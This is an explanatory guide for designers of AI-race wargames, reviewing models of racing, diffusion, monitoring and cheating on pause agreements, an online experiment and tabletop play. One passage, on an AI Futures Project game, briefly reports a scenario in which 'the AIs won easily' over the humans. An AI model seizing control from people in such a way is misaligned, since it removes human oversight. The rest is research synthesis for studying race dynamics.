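Most of the harm comes from teams learning their own strength, because a weak team then knows it must cut corners to have a chance. Learning the rival's strength as well can help, because some pairs of teams discover that one is much stronger than the other. The facilitator controls what teams know by putting scores on a public board, on private sheets or behind a screen.

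Extra teams make the race more dangerous because the best two are likely to be closer in capability. With enmity at 1 and all capabilities known, the average risk rises from 67% with two teams to 83% with five. According to *Racing to the Precipice*, extra teams and extra enmity raise the risk most when taking risks matters more than skill. Diffusion that makes several lagging teams competitive therefore adds to the danger even if the gap between the leader and its nearest rival does not shrink.

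In that model the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck. If one of two states has a score that is k higher, its chance of winning is

1 / (1 + e^(−mk))

where m is the "decisiveness" of the race. A lead of 0.2 gives a 55% chance of winning when m is 1, 73% when m is 5 and 98% when m is 20. Decisiveness is low when researchers must search widely for something that works, and high when the new technology is a version of an existing one.

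They find that more decisive races are usually more dangerous, because skipping a few precautions raises the chance of winning by more. Making capabilities public leads states that are far apart to compete less and states that are close to cut safety drastically. The first effect is larger unless the race is highly decisive, so openness usually lowers the risk compared with each state knowing only its own capabilities. To illustrate the effect of not knowing a rival's capabilities, they cite Einstein, who said in 1947 that he would have done nothing for the atomic bomb had he known that Germany would fail to build one.

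Diffusion could make a race more decisive as well as narrow the gap, because once a method is public, everyone follows the same route and less depends on luck. Rolling dice for success makes the race less decisive. In the structured version of Intelligence Rising, if any six counts as a success, a team with four units of talent gets a technology before a team with two only 54% of the time. They get it at the same time 24% of the time, and the weaker team gets it first 22% of the time. A designer who replaces those dice with a fixed rule makes the race far more decisive, and should expect players to take more risks for small leads.

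Emery-Xu and colleagues also let the losing state's behaviour affect the risk. The more the loser's precautions matter relative to the winner's, the more dangerous the race is, because safety becomes a public good that each state hopes the other will provide. Fast diffusion creates this situation by giving several actors dangerous systems.

### Why a wide gap isn't always safe

In the models so far, a wide gap lets the leader relax. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, examine when states deploy a technology before learning how to make it safe. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the laggard isn't very capable, the laggard doesn't use the risky technology unless it catches up. But a very hostile rival that is far behind has little to lose by deploying it anyway. Emery-Xu and colleagues, describing an earlier version of the work, report that a larger gap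 lowers the risk when enmity is low but raises it when enmity is high.

The leader can also offer diffusion in exchange for restraint. In *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), the laggard gives up work on one type of technology, and the leader shares knowledge about others in return. When being ahead is very valuable, this deal prevents a race only if the gap is neither too wide nor too narrow. A game can allow such a deal by letting the leader raise δ for civilian technologies as long as the laggard keeps a promise not to work on weapons.

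Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three companies advancing from the Automated Coder to AI that surpasses human scientists, on the same capability scale as the follower equation. Racing companies are assumed to take 18 months, and a rule that sets one pace for all of them would stretch this to 69 months. In the special case where every company immediately published all its capability findings, they would slow to that same pace without a rule. No company could get ahead, so there would be no contest. Each company's research would also advance everyone's AI, so each would bear all of the danger that its own research added.

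The numbers depend on assumptions such as a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed, which falls to about 4% at the slower pace. Real releases are also late and incomplete, and they reach foreign rivals who never joined the arrangement. Partial openness can therefore produce a close race while leaving a prize to compete for. In a game, doubling how much is published won't necessarily move the outcome halfway towards that of publishing everything.

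### Hidden progress and the temptation to break a deal

Agreements depend on knowing what a rival has built, which is different from being able to build it. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two companies each choose a speed between zero and some maximum. A safety threshold, representing what safety research and institutions can handle, rises at a slower, constant speed. When the leading company is above the threshold, a disaster can end both companies' profits. Each company earns more as its own capability rises and less as its rival's does.

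Racing means going at full speed, and pacing means that both companies rise together along the threshold. This example assumes that safety advances at half the maximum speed, that a company's own progress affects its profits twice as strongly as its rival's progress does, and that the risk is constant above the threshold. In the paper's units, with the effects on profit set at 2 and 1, only racing is stable if the risk is below 0.5. If the risk is above 1, the companies pace and constant racing is no longer stable. In between, both patterns are stable, so under the same rules one group of players could race while another paces, depending on what the players expect of their rivals.

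The game then adds a delay between building an AI model and deploying it. Until deployment, the rival can't see the AI model and its owner earns nothing from it. Suppose the maximum speed is 14 points a year, safety advances at 7, and the delay is six months. A company that secretly stops pacing can build a lead of 3.5 points before its rival can see it. The rival then races too, but the lead is permanent. A one-year delay would allow a lead of 7 points, so longer delays make breaking the arrangement more attractive.

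A pacing arrangement fails at any delay when the risk is below the lower cutoff, and can survive any delay when the risk is above the upper one. Between the cutoffs, it can survive delays up to a maximum that depends on the risk. With one of the paper's sets of illustrative profit and discount rates, raising the risk from 0.6 to 0.8 quadruples that maximum.

Fudenberg and Koh's companies learn nothing from each other, so the cheat's lead never shrinks. With δ at 10%, half of that lead would disappear within seven months of the rival seeing the model, and the cheat would gain less. A deal is therefore most at risk when progress stays hidden for a long time and then diffuses slowly. A game needs separate settings for how long progress stays hidden and how fast it diffuses. For example, an outside evaluator working in each company could report its scores to everyone at the end of each turn without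 passing on any methods.

### How long an agreement to pause can last

Gan combines diffusion, monitoring and cheating in one calculation, using the follower equation described with the catch-up rules. Two countries have paused development, and at each review date they reconsider whether the agreement is worth keeping. Either could secretly resume development, and the other has to discover this before the cheater gains a decisive advantage. If the follower cheats, it gains that advantage by passing the leader, which is still paused.

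| Input | Assumed value |
|---|---|
| Follower's position at the start | 6 months behind, and 12 months from catching a halted leader |
| Computing power | Doubles every 6 months, even during the pause |
| Length of the pause | 36 months |
| Time in which the follower must catch a cheating leader | 12 months throughout |
| Time needed to restart after discovering a breach | None |
| Value to each country if both pause | 2.5 |
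| Value of cheating without an answer | 3.2 |
| Value if both race | 1.0 |
| Value of waiting while the other side advances | 0.6 |
| Cost of monitoring to each country | 27 times the monthly rate at which it would discover a breach |

A side that cheats undetected gains 0.7 over continuing to cooperate, and one that is caught loses 1.5. Cheating therefore has no expected gain once the chance of discovery reaches 0.7/2.2, or about 32%. At the start, monitors have 12 months to find a breach, so they can work slowly and cheaply. But both sides keep adding chips during the pause, so a secret programme that begins later catches up faster. The follower would need 8.6 months to catch up if it began after a year and 5.7 months if it began after two, even though the capability gap stays the same.

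Each country gains 1.5 from pausing instead of racing, so it won't spend more than that on monitoring. At the assumed cost of monitoring, that is enough only while catching up takes at least 6.9 months. After month 18.9, catching up takes less time than that, and the countries can't sustain cooperation.

| Change to the base case | Last month in which cooperation holds |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
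| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never starts |
| Restarting takes two months | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Both sides do equal, verified safety research | 25.5 |
| Follower has as much computing power as the leader | Never starts |

With half the monitoring cost, the model stops applying after month 31.8, because the pause would then be scheduled to end before a cheater could catch up.

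The follower in the last row is still six months behind, but it relies entirely on its own research and catches up in 4.4 months instead of 12. Deterring this follower takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring. If monitoring cost half as much, an agreement with it could start, but by Gan's formula the agreement would last only about five months.

These results might suggest that diffusion helps agreements only when comparing followers with the same lag, because the one that depends on diffusion is slower. If the designer halves a given follower's δ, its catch-up time rises from 12 months to 14.9, so less diffusion gives the leader more time.

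Gan acknowledges that the dates depend heavily on payoffs chosen without evidence. These payoffs assume a 40% chance of catastrophe if both sides race and 10% if both pause, whereas the model's simulations give 80% and 2.3%. With the simulated figures, the leader would at first rather let a cheating rival win than restart such a dangerous race. Its threat to respond therefore isn't believable, and cooperation holds only between months 6.1 and 10.4. A designer can rely more on the direction of the results than on the exact date of month 18.9.

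The facilitator can convert the monitoring rates into dice rolls. In the base case, monitors need about a 17% chance of discovering a breach in the first six-month turn, which is the chance of rolling a 6 on one die. By month 18 they need 28%, which is almost exactly the most that the two countries will pay for. If monitoring cost half as much, the countries could afford 49%.

### An experiment with real players

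All of this assumes that players calculate well. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave. Of the 471 people they recruited online, 340 finished. Each played a company racing one other company, and in every round both chose Safe or Unsafe development at the same time.

Choosing Safe moved a company one step forward, and choosing Unsafe moved it one and a half. Unsafe also immediately paid 2.4 units against a rival that chose Safe and 2 against one that chose Unsafe, while Safe paid 1 and 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each further round. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and the two split the prize if they tied. However, a winner or a tied player could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The probability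 of a setback was the share of rounds in which that player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by the group's maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%.

The researchers had registered two main predictions in advance, and both failed. People chose Unsafe as often when the maximum risk was 60% as when it was 90%. Their appetite for risk, measured beforehand with a choice of gambles, didn't predict their choices either. The researchers added the 10% group after seeing how people played, and it chose Unsafe significantly more often than the other two.

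The rules may explain why 60% and 90% made so little difference. In a nine-round race against a rival that always chooses Safe, a single Unsafe round wins the whole prize, which makes the race as decisive as possible in Emery-Xu and colleagues' terms. Even in the 90% group, that round carries only a 10% risk of a setback. The player can expect about 99 units, compared with 59 if both always choose Safe.

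The researchers then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 players. The clearest was that players tended to choose Unsafe after their rival had done so. In the simplest analysis that included the previous round, a rival's Unsafe choice more than doubled the odds that a player would choose Unsafe. The effect was significant in every version of this analysis, but it narrowly missed significance in a different statistical model that the researchers had registered in advance (p = 0.057; the usual cutoff is 0.05).

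The finding in the paper's title is weaker:

| Analysis | Effect of being further ahead on choosing Unsafe | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Previous choices and position, with no interactions | Slightly more likely | Between 0.05 and 0.1 |
| With interactions | Less likely after both chose Safe | 0.113 |
| With interactions and the player's first choice | Less likely after both chose Safe | 0.048 |
| Registered model, with interactions | Less likely after both chose Safe | 0.064 |

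In the one significant version, being a step further behind raises the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a third, but only after a round in which both players chose Safe. After a round in which both chose Unsafe, the estimates suggest instead that the player who was ahead was more likely to choose Unsafe again. Position is also hard to separate from behaviour, because players get ahead by choosing Unsafe.

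Fernández Domingos and Han caution that these patterns are exploratory and don't establish cause. Every pair competed under the same rules, so the experiment can't show how people would behave with less competition. Nothing passed between the players, and a setback hurt only the player who suffered it. A designer can infer that players will probably copy a rival's visible risk-taking. It is plausible that laggards gamble more, but testing this would require researchers to set the gap between players themselves.

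### Racing and attacks in Intelligence Rising

Players in Intelligence Rising compete for hours, have more actions available, and face a disaster that affects everyone. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that when all research was public, a race among the technology companies almost always developed. The companies favoured projects that would speed up later research and competed to be first to each promising advance. They spent much of their time telling governments that safety was important, but they left safety work until late or tried to get governments to pay for it.

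This looks like the close race that the models predict under fast diffusion. But the facilitators don't say how often companies raced when research was secret, so publicity may not have been the cause. The rules also reward companies for reaching the most advanced AI.

In "quite a few games", the runner-up attacked to stop the leader from getting there. Usually the runner-up was a bloc, such as China and Tencent, or the United States and Alphabet. For instance, China and Tencent might learn from public research or espionage that Alphabet was close, then launch a joint cyber operation to halt the project or steal the result. Sometimes the attack was military. The laggard can't attack in any of the race models above, so a game based only on them would make a long lead look safer than it is.

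The attacks make sense if the runner-up expects to lose for good. The most advanced AI arrives at the end of the game, leaving no turns to catch up. Fast diffusion earlier in the game can't reassure a player who thinks the last step is final. The facilitators came to see a guarantee of each state's autonomy as critical to a good outcome. In the race model's terms, such a guarantee lowers enmity.

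Players agreed to slow down or jointly develop the most advanced AI in only a few games, and defections were common in those. The facilitator can secretly ask each party whether it complies, and cheating is easier if the players put little effort into verification. No team in the observed games delayed deploying the most advanced AI because of imminent safety concerns, although the facilitator explicitly offered that choice in almost all of them.

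The last result is striking because many players already knew about AI risk, but it is weak evidence about real companies. Players who have spent an afternoon working towards an ending want to see it, and a bad roll does them no real harm. A designer who wants to know whether caution is possible could let the game continue after the first deployment, so that teams have a reason to wait.

### What to expect at each diffusion rate

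Neither the experiment nor the accounts of Intelligence Rising compared different diffusion rates, so their results are listed below under the rate that, in our judgement, their conditions most resemble. "Play" means that facilitators observed the behaviour in Intelligence Rising. The pause lengths come from the worked example.

| Behaviour | Slow diffusion (about 5% a month) | Medium diffusion (about 10% a month) | Fast diffusion (20% a month or more) |
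|---|---|---|---|
| Skipping safety to get ahead | Theory: tempting in a close race, because the extra lead lasts | Theory: rises or falls depending on whether diffusion shrinks the gap or the cost of losing more | Theory: severe if the first to finish takes everything, weak if everyone shares everything at once |
| Leader pausing alone | Theory: possible for about 10 months | Theory: possible for about 5 months | Theory: possible for less than 3 months |
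| Delaying the final deployment for safety | Play: no team did so | Theory: possible if the gap is large compared with the cost of safety | Theory: unlikely without an agreement |
| Runner-up's response | Play: attacks the leader in quite a few games | Experiment: may take more risks after falling behind, on weak evidence | Experiment: tends to copy a rival's unsafe choice |
| Competition among companies | Theory: weak laggards hold back unless they catch up | Theory: more companies in contention, and smaller gaps between them | Play: almost always a race when all research is public |
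| Agreement to pause | Theory: easier to keep, because there is more time to answer a breach | Theory: lasts about a year and a half on Gan's assumptions | Theory: needs more monitoring and may never start |
| Secretly breaking an agreement | Theory: most tempting, because a hidden lead lasts | Play: common in the few games with an agreement | Theory: less rewarding once the rival can see and copy the result |

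## Checking whether a game makes leads too durable or too fragile

Expectations about slow or fast diffusion help a designer only if the game really runs at the rate in its rulebook. Turn length, victory conditions and the starting date also affect how long a lead lasts, and they are easy to overlook. A check takes five steps:

1. Run the catch-up rule on a past period, without players, and compare its gap with the measured one.
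2. Write down what the rule predicts for an event that would separate it from other rules.
3. Play the game, then replay it with δ halved and with δ doubled.
4. Mark the results that occur in all three runs.
5. After each run, ask the players what lead they believed they had, before showing them the scores.

### Running the rule on a past period

The most recent period is the easiest to test. Epoch AI found open-weight models about 7 points behind in October 2025 and 8 points behind in early 2026, with a confidence interval of 7 to 11. The middle settings start at 7 points and stay there, so they pass. Passing is weak evidence for them, though, because the designer chose δ to hold the gap at 7, and the settings where diffusion supplies 20% or 80% of the follower's progress hold it there too.

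A period when the speed of progress changed is a harder test. In September 2024, the public frontier sped up from about 6 points a year to 14. Suppose the open-weight developers were then six months behind, which was 3 points at the old speed. The table gives the gap under each rule 18 months later, in March 2026.

| Share of the follower's progress from diffusion before the change | Gap if its own research kept the old speed | Gap if its own research sped up as much as the leader's |
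|---|---|---|
| 20% | 12.0 points | 4.8 points |
| 50% | 9.2 points | 6.1 points |
| 80% | 7.5 points | 6.6 points |

The rule with the least diffusion gives a result above the measured interval in the first column and below it in the second. The rule with the most diffusion gives results inside the interval or just below it. This favours a large share for diffusion, but only slightly, because a 20% share also gives a gap of 8 points if the follower's own research sped up by about three quarters, and nobody knows how much it did.

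The starting gap matters even more. If the open developers began a year (6 points) behind, the 20% rule with faster research gives 8.1 points and the 80% rule gives 11.6, which reverses the ranking. A designer running this test should try several starting gaps and reject only the rules that fail with all of them.

### Events that would separate the rules

Three kinds of event would be more informative: a company pauses, the leaders stop releasing models, or the follower loses access to the leaders' products. These predictions use the China and United States settings, with a starting gap of 7 points. Distillation and watching products account for 64% of the diffusion, as in the middle settings.

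| Share of the follower's progress from diffusion | Gap six months after the leader pauses | Gap a year after the leaders stop releasing models | Gap a year after the follower loses all access to their products |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.7 points | 8.3 points | 8.7 points |
| 50% | 1.5 points | 9.8 points | 10.8 points |
| 80% | 2.2 points | 11.1 points | 12.4 points |

The rules' predictions differ most after a loss of access, but the highest and lowest are still less than 4 points apart, little more than the uncertainty of a single ECI score. An observer would need to average several models over several months to tell the rules apart. After a pause begins, the time the follower takes to draw level distinguishes the rules better than the gap does, because it ranges from 6.7 to 12.1 months. The pause would have to last that long, and the other frontier companies would have to join it,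 because otherwise the follower could keep learning from them.

There has not yet been a clean example of such an event, because the American measures of autumn 2026 restricted computing power and distillation at almost the same time. A designer can still write down predictions now and later discard the rules whose predictions turn out badly wrong.

### Replaying the game

In the replays, only δ should change. The starting gap and the follower's own research stay as they were, and the facilitator can even reuse the dice rolls. With the middle settings, the three games diverge like this:

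| | δ halved | δ as designed | δ doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap after a year | 9.8 points | 7.0 points | 4.0 points |
| Catch-up time if the leader then stops | 12.7 months | 8.3 months | 4.6 months |

A leader who wants six months for safety tests has time for them in two of the three games. If the players' main conclusion was that the leader had time to be careful, it no longer holds after the doubling.

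People who remember a game can't replay it without being influenced by what happened the first time. A designer can use three different groups, but differences between the groups are then mixed with the effects of δ. An easier method is to keep the written orders from one game and recalculate the scores turn by turn with a different δ. At the first turn where a player would have seen a noticeably different score, the facilitator asks whether that player would have changed the order.

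AI models can also play the game. *AGI multi-agent alignment simulation* describes a race in which models play Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and DeepSeek and compete for computing power, capital and influence in yearly steps. Designers could run a simulation like this many times with each value of δ. Yearly steps are too long to show lags of a few months, though, and models may not respond to pressure as people do. The simulation is probably most useful for finding which results are sensitive to δ before holding a session with human players.

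With only one run at each value of the diffusion rate δ, a result can survive or fail by chance. Suppose the runner-up attacks in half of all games whatever the value of δ. The attack will then occur in one or two of three runs 75% of the time, and in all three 12.5% of the time. A designer with one run per value should therefore describe a surviving result as "not shown to depend on δ". Results that hold across several runs at each value deserve more confidence.

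### Asking what lead players believed they had

Players respond to the lead they think they have, which may be very different from the one on the facilitator's sheet. In the six runs of RAND's Two Moonshots scenario, Predd and colleagues found that participants who thought reaching AGI first would bring a first-mover advantage recommended a more aggressive response that would have bypassed the government's normal procedures. They also gave more serious thought to options that could destabilise relations with China.

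That exercise gave no number for diffusion, so each participant privately assumed one. A facilitator could run the scenario with two groups, telling one that any lead would last for years and the other that it would fade within six months. If both groups gave the same advice, beliefs about how long a lead lasts would matter less than the six runs suggest.

In a game with scores, it is enough to ask each player two questions. How many months would your nearest rival have needed to catch up if you had stopped? What was the best model you thought that rival had? Players should write down their answers in the middle of the game as well as at the end, because the ending will affect how they remember it.

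If a leader raced because it thought a rival was two months behind when the rival was actually eight months behind, the game shows what happens when players misjudge a rival. Halving δ might change nothing in that game, and a designer who looked only at the scores would wrongly conclude that diffusion doesn't matter.

### Simultaneous winners in Intelligence Rising

Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that in Intelligence Rising, several teams often reached the final technology on the same last turn. This could mean that the game makes leads too fragile, or it could result from the two-year turns, which CSER traces to the original free-form version.

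Two-year turns alone would produce many ties. If one team is six months ahead of another, and the leader is equally likely to finish at any point in a turn, both teams finish in the same turn 75% of the time. The figure is 88% for a three-month lead and 50% for a one-year lead.

Public breakthroughs and theft also contribute. All teams share one technology tree, so two teams can begin the last step together even if only one did the earlier work. A rough calculation of how much each cause could matter assumes that, late in the game, the leader has ten units of talent on the final technology and the runner-up has six. Each unit rolls one die, and a team succeeds if any of its dice shows a six. The last column adds a one-in-three chance that the runner-up steals the technology in the turn when the leader completes it.

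| Version of the game | Chance of a tie without theft | Chance of a tie with theft |
|---|---|---|
| Two-year turns, both teams start the last step together | 59% | 69% |
| Two-year turns, the runner-up starts one turn later | 10% | 39% |
| Six-month turns at the same research speeds, both start together | 17% | 35% |

In this example, the two-year turn and the shared start matter most, because removing either one prevents most ties. Theft adds few ties when they are already common but many when they are rare. The talent and the odds are assumptions, and no published counts of ties exist to check them against. A facilitator could find the real share of ties from each cause by recording, for each final turn, when every team became able to start the last step and whether it stole anything.

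The ties may be realistic, since with measured lags of a few months, two developers may well reach the same level within two years of each other. The game's mistake is to treat them as simultaneous, because a leader six months ahead would have had time to deploy its system, attack, bargain or warn the others. If two teams succeed in the same turn, the facilitator can roll a die to decide the half-year in which each finished, and let the earlier one act first.

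Another rule makes some leads too durable. In one version, a team wins outright if its hard, soft or cyber power, or its budget, stays three points above the next highest for a full turn. In a session from that version, Alphabet openly researched the last step towards AGI, and China attacked it with cyber operations and conventional weapons. The attacks left Alphabet with one unit of talent, and its roll failed. China then took control of the world through its lead in cyber power. Rivals could catch up in AI in that game, but a lead outside AI decided it, and a designer who checks only δ would miss that problem.

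### A late start in an AI Futures Project game

In one AI Futures Project game, the players tried a scenario in which China's leaders were competent, feared losing control of AI, and also refused to accept American dominance. Everyone else acted as the players expected they would in reality. The AIs won easily. One player had been in an earlier game in which the American government was competent and worried instead, and the humans won that game by agreeing to pause.

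China put its resources into closing the gap in computing power but still had nothing to offer the American side, which was ahead and wouldn't negotiate. Play began about nine months before superintelligence. Adler's account of another session describes rounds that each cover a few months, so China would have had about three rounds. At the middle diffusion rate, only 53% of any change in the steady gap takes effect within nine months. Building new chip factories would take longer than the entire game. One person involved thought China could have pressed for a deal earlier and more boldly. That is plausible, but the starting date had already ruled out most other strategies.

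Concentrated computing power also helped the leader. One company's AIs made up about a fifth of the world's AI population at first. Later, while that company kept its best model to itself, the model ran on about half the world's computing power. The AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* forecast that the leading American developer would have 15% to 20% of the world's advanced computing power in 2026 and 2027, and that a centralised Chinese programme would have 10%. Under Gan's assumption about computing power, a programme with 10% researches at 71% of the speed of a rival with 20%, and at 45% of the speed of a rival with 50%.

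The game probably overstated how durable a lead is over several years, though it may be right about the last nine months before superintelligence. The organisers could test whether the result depends on the start date by rerunning the scenario from two years earlier. They could also cap the leader at a fifth of the world's computing power and see whether China's position improves.

The game also let a lead in computing power disappear. After missiles destroyed many data centres, each month of chip production in Taiwan equalled a much larger share of the chips that remained. A rule that fixes each player's share of the world's chips would have left the leader's advantage intact.

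### Leads between companies

Evidence since 2023 supports the criticism that games make companies' leads too durable. GPT-4 stayed ahead on most tests for about a year, until Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus in March 2024. Since then rivals have usually matched a record within months, and once within seven weeks. The AI Futures Project itself says companies constantly learn one another's methods by talking to each other's models, reading what rivals publish and hiring their researchers. It thinks these leaks are why all the big companies in both countries are within about a year of each other.

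The AI Futures Project's scenarios assume different leads. *AI 2027* puts the other companies 3 to 9 months behind its fictional leader, while *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* has American rivals about a month apart. The measured range of zero to seven months includes the one-month gap and most of the 3-to-9-month range. One member of the project has since come to think that the race is closer than *AI 2027* assumed. The project's games keep the American companies separate.

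The strongest counterargument is that companies have unreleased internal models, but their rivals have them too, and equal release delays don't change the gap between companies. Unequal computing power and flattering benchmarks also matter less among the leading American companies, which all have large data centres and don't depend on tests that only followers train for.

Games that let one company stay a year ahead by default therefore make its lead too durable. A long lead needs an explanation within the game, such as AI that speeds up one company's research well before the others'. An organiser who includes such an explanation should state that it is an assumption of the scenario rather than something the players discovered.

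### Leads between states

China also lags the United States by months, and its companies have repeatedly come close to matching American releases. But they had access to American models and rented foreign chips, and the gap looks wider on private tests. The criticism that games make leads too fragile is therefore stronger when applied to states.

*Why America Wins* estimated that in 2024 the United States had about 75% of the world's advanced AI chips and China had 15%. Among individual companies, OpenAI had 5% to 10% of the world total and DeepSeek had barely 1%. The scenario still keeps China only 3 to 6 months behind because China pools two thirds of its chips in one project, while American chips stay divided among companies.

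The catch-up rule gives similar figures. With Gan's assumption and the middle diffusion rate, a Chinese programme with 10% of the world's computing power settles about 3 months behind an American company with 17.5%. DeepSeek, with 1% against 7.5% for OpenAI, settles more than 7 months behind. Pooling the country's chips thus shortens the Chinese player's lag by over four months, so it should be an action that takes time and resources. Giving China a single score from the first turn means assuming that the chips are already pooled.

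*Securing the AGI Laurel*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, makes the same point about national totals. It counts 14.3 million AI chips in the United States and 4.6 million in China, but argues that China needs only enough chips in one place for one laboratory to match its American rivals. It estimated that China had enough for a leading training run, which it put at around 100,000 chips. That comparison is now out of date, because Colossus 2 alone has the computing power of about 1.1 million H100s.

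Anthropic's *2028 AI leadership* describes two scenarios, one in which the United States closes the gaps in its controls and one in which it leaves them open. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now-or-never moment for Washington*, the United States has a lead of 12 to 24 months in the first scenario, while Chinese laboratories come close to parity in the second. Anthropic sells models that compete with Chinese ones and wants the stricter controls, so its figures are best treated as values to test.

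The catch-up rule barely allows the long lead. Under the middle settings, blocking all distillation and halving China's computing power on the same day produces a gap of 12.6 points, or nearly 11 months, after two years. If the chip shortage also reduces how much China can absorb, the gap is 15.2 points, or 13 months. Both cases assume perfect enforcement from the first day. A 24-month lead would need something more, such as an American company whose AI had sharply accelerated its research.

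A game makes the American lead too fragile if China catches up within two years without special effort or help, and too durable if China can never get closer than a year behind, whatever it does. How far China closes the gap should depend on players' decisions about chips, access and pooling during the game.

### What older technologies can show

OpenAI's GPT-3, published in May 2020, was the first large language model to prompt a wave of imitation. *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, a 2022 Rethink Priorities study by Cottier, traced how eight similar models followed it. DeepMind built a better model, Gopher, after 7 months. Meta's OPT-175B, the first successful replication of GPT-3 itself, followed after 23 months.

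A game needs separate rates for different followers to reproduce both figures. DeepMind already had the chips, data and engineers, and mainly lacked the insight that such models were so useful. For most others, the main obstacle was computing power, followed by expertise. Waiting made replication cheaper. Cottier estimates that computing for the final training run cost OpenAI $12 million and Meta $1.7 million, a difference due largely to better chips.

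Gopher also shows that measured lags can be misleading, because followers, like leaders, can hide their progress. DeepMind had Gopher in December 2020 but published it a year later, so an outsider going by DeepMind's announcements would have thought the company was 19 months behind instead of 7. Cottier also estimates that without the published papers, another developer would have needed about six months (range 1 to 18) to either build a model as capable as GPT-3 or discover the scaling laws behind it.

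Designers can't use the GPT-3 case to set a diffusion rate for 2026, because every large developer now watches every release. After GPT-3, nobody had to hurry, and part of Meta's 23 months passed before anyone there tried to copy it.

Nuclear weapons spread far more slowly. The United States tested its first atomic bomb in July 1945, and the Soviet Union followed 49 months later. Soviet spies had obtained the American plutonium design, and the first Soviet bomb was close to a copy, but the country still had to find uranium and build reactors. This is a good precedent for a game in which a follower steals a method but lacks the resources to use it. Britain tested a bomb in 1952, France in 1960 and China in 1964, and only nine countries have nuclear weapons today.

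Followers also changed order. France tested an atomic bomb before China did, but then took eight and a half years to test a hydrogen bomb. China took 32 months and tested its hydrogen bomb before France. A catch-up rule that only moves each follower towards a fixed distance behind the leader couldn't produce this change in order.

The comparison with nuclear weapons fails because a bomb can't be copied like a file, and many countries that could have built one chose not to or signed a treaty against it. An old bomb also remains a deterrent however good the leader's newest one is, whereas a follower in AI has to catch up with a leader that keeps improving.

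A 2026 study of international patent records by WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property, found that in the early 1970s an invention was first cited in a foreign patent about 2.8 years after filing. By 2020 this had fallen to less than two years, and information technology was about 15% faster than the average. Foreign citations took 12% longer than domestic ones in 1988, but that gap had almost vanished.

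However, inventions are much easier to cite than to reuse. WIPO also identified breakthrough inventions by their new combinations of patent categories, then looked for later patents with the same combinations. China reused less than 5% of American breakthroughs within five years and 28% after twenty. The United States reused 70% of Chinese breakthroughs within five years. WIPO attributes the difference to absorptive capacity.

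Turning these shares into a δ would be a mistake. Spread evenly over twenty years, 28% is about 0.14% a month, a sixtieth of the middle setting for AI. The figure covers all technologies and includes decades in which China patented little. Many inventions are never patented, and companies rarely patent the details of how they train a model. The records do support giving followers different capacities to absorb what they see. They also suggest that the leader can copy followers' breakthroughs faster than they copy its own.

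### Signs of a bad rule

Some faults are visible during play, before any calculation. If the leader doesn't ask about rivals' scores, buys no security and never hesitates over a pause, the gap is probably growing whatever the others do. The facilitator should then work out the catch-up time. If it exceeds the time left in the game, the followers have no reason to keep competing, and the designer should raise δ or start earlier.

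Another sign is that followers stop doing research, usually because they have noticed that they can copy rivals without it. They are right if copying depends only on a fixed delay. With the middle settings, a follower that halves its own research eventually trails by 10.5 points instead of 7, but after one six-month turn it has lost only 1.4 points. Players may not notice a loss that small, so the facilitator should show them how far behind they will eventually fall, or make their ability to absorb others' work decline when they neglect their own research.

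If every game ends in a tie, the designer should check the length of the turns before changing δ. If the facilitator's notes show teams finishing months apart within the same turn, shorter turns will separate them. If the scores converged long before the end, diffusion is too fast for the starting gap. If the scores were far apart until the final turn, the cause is probably theft or a last technology that every team could start at the same time.
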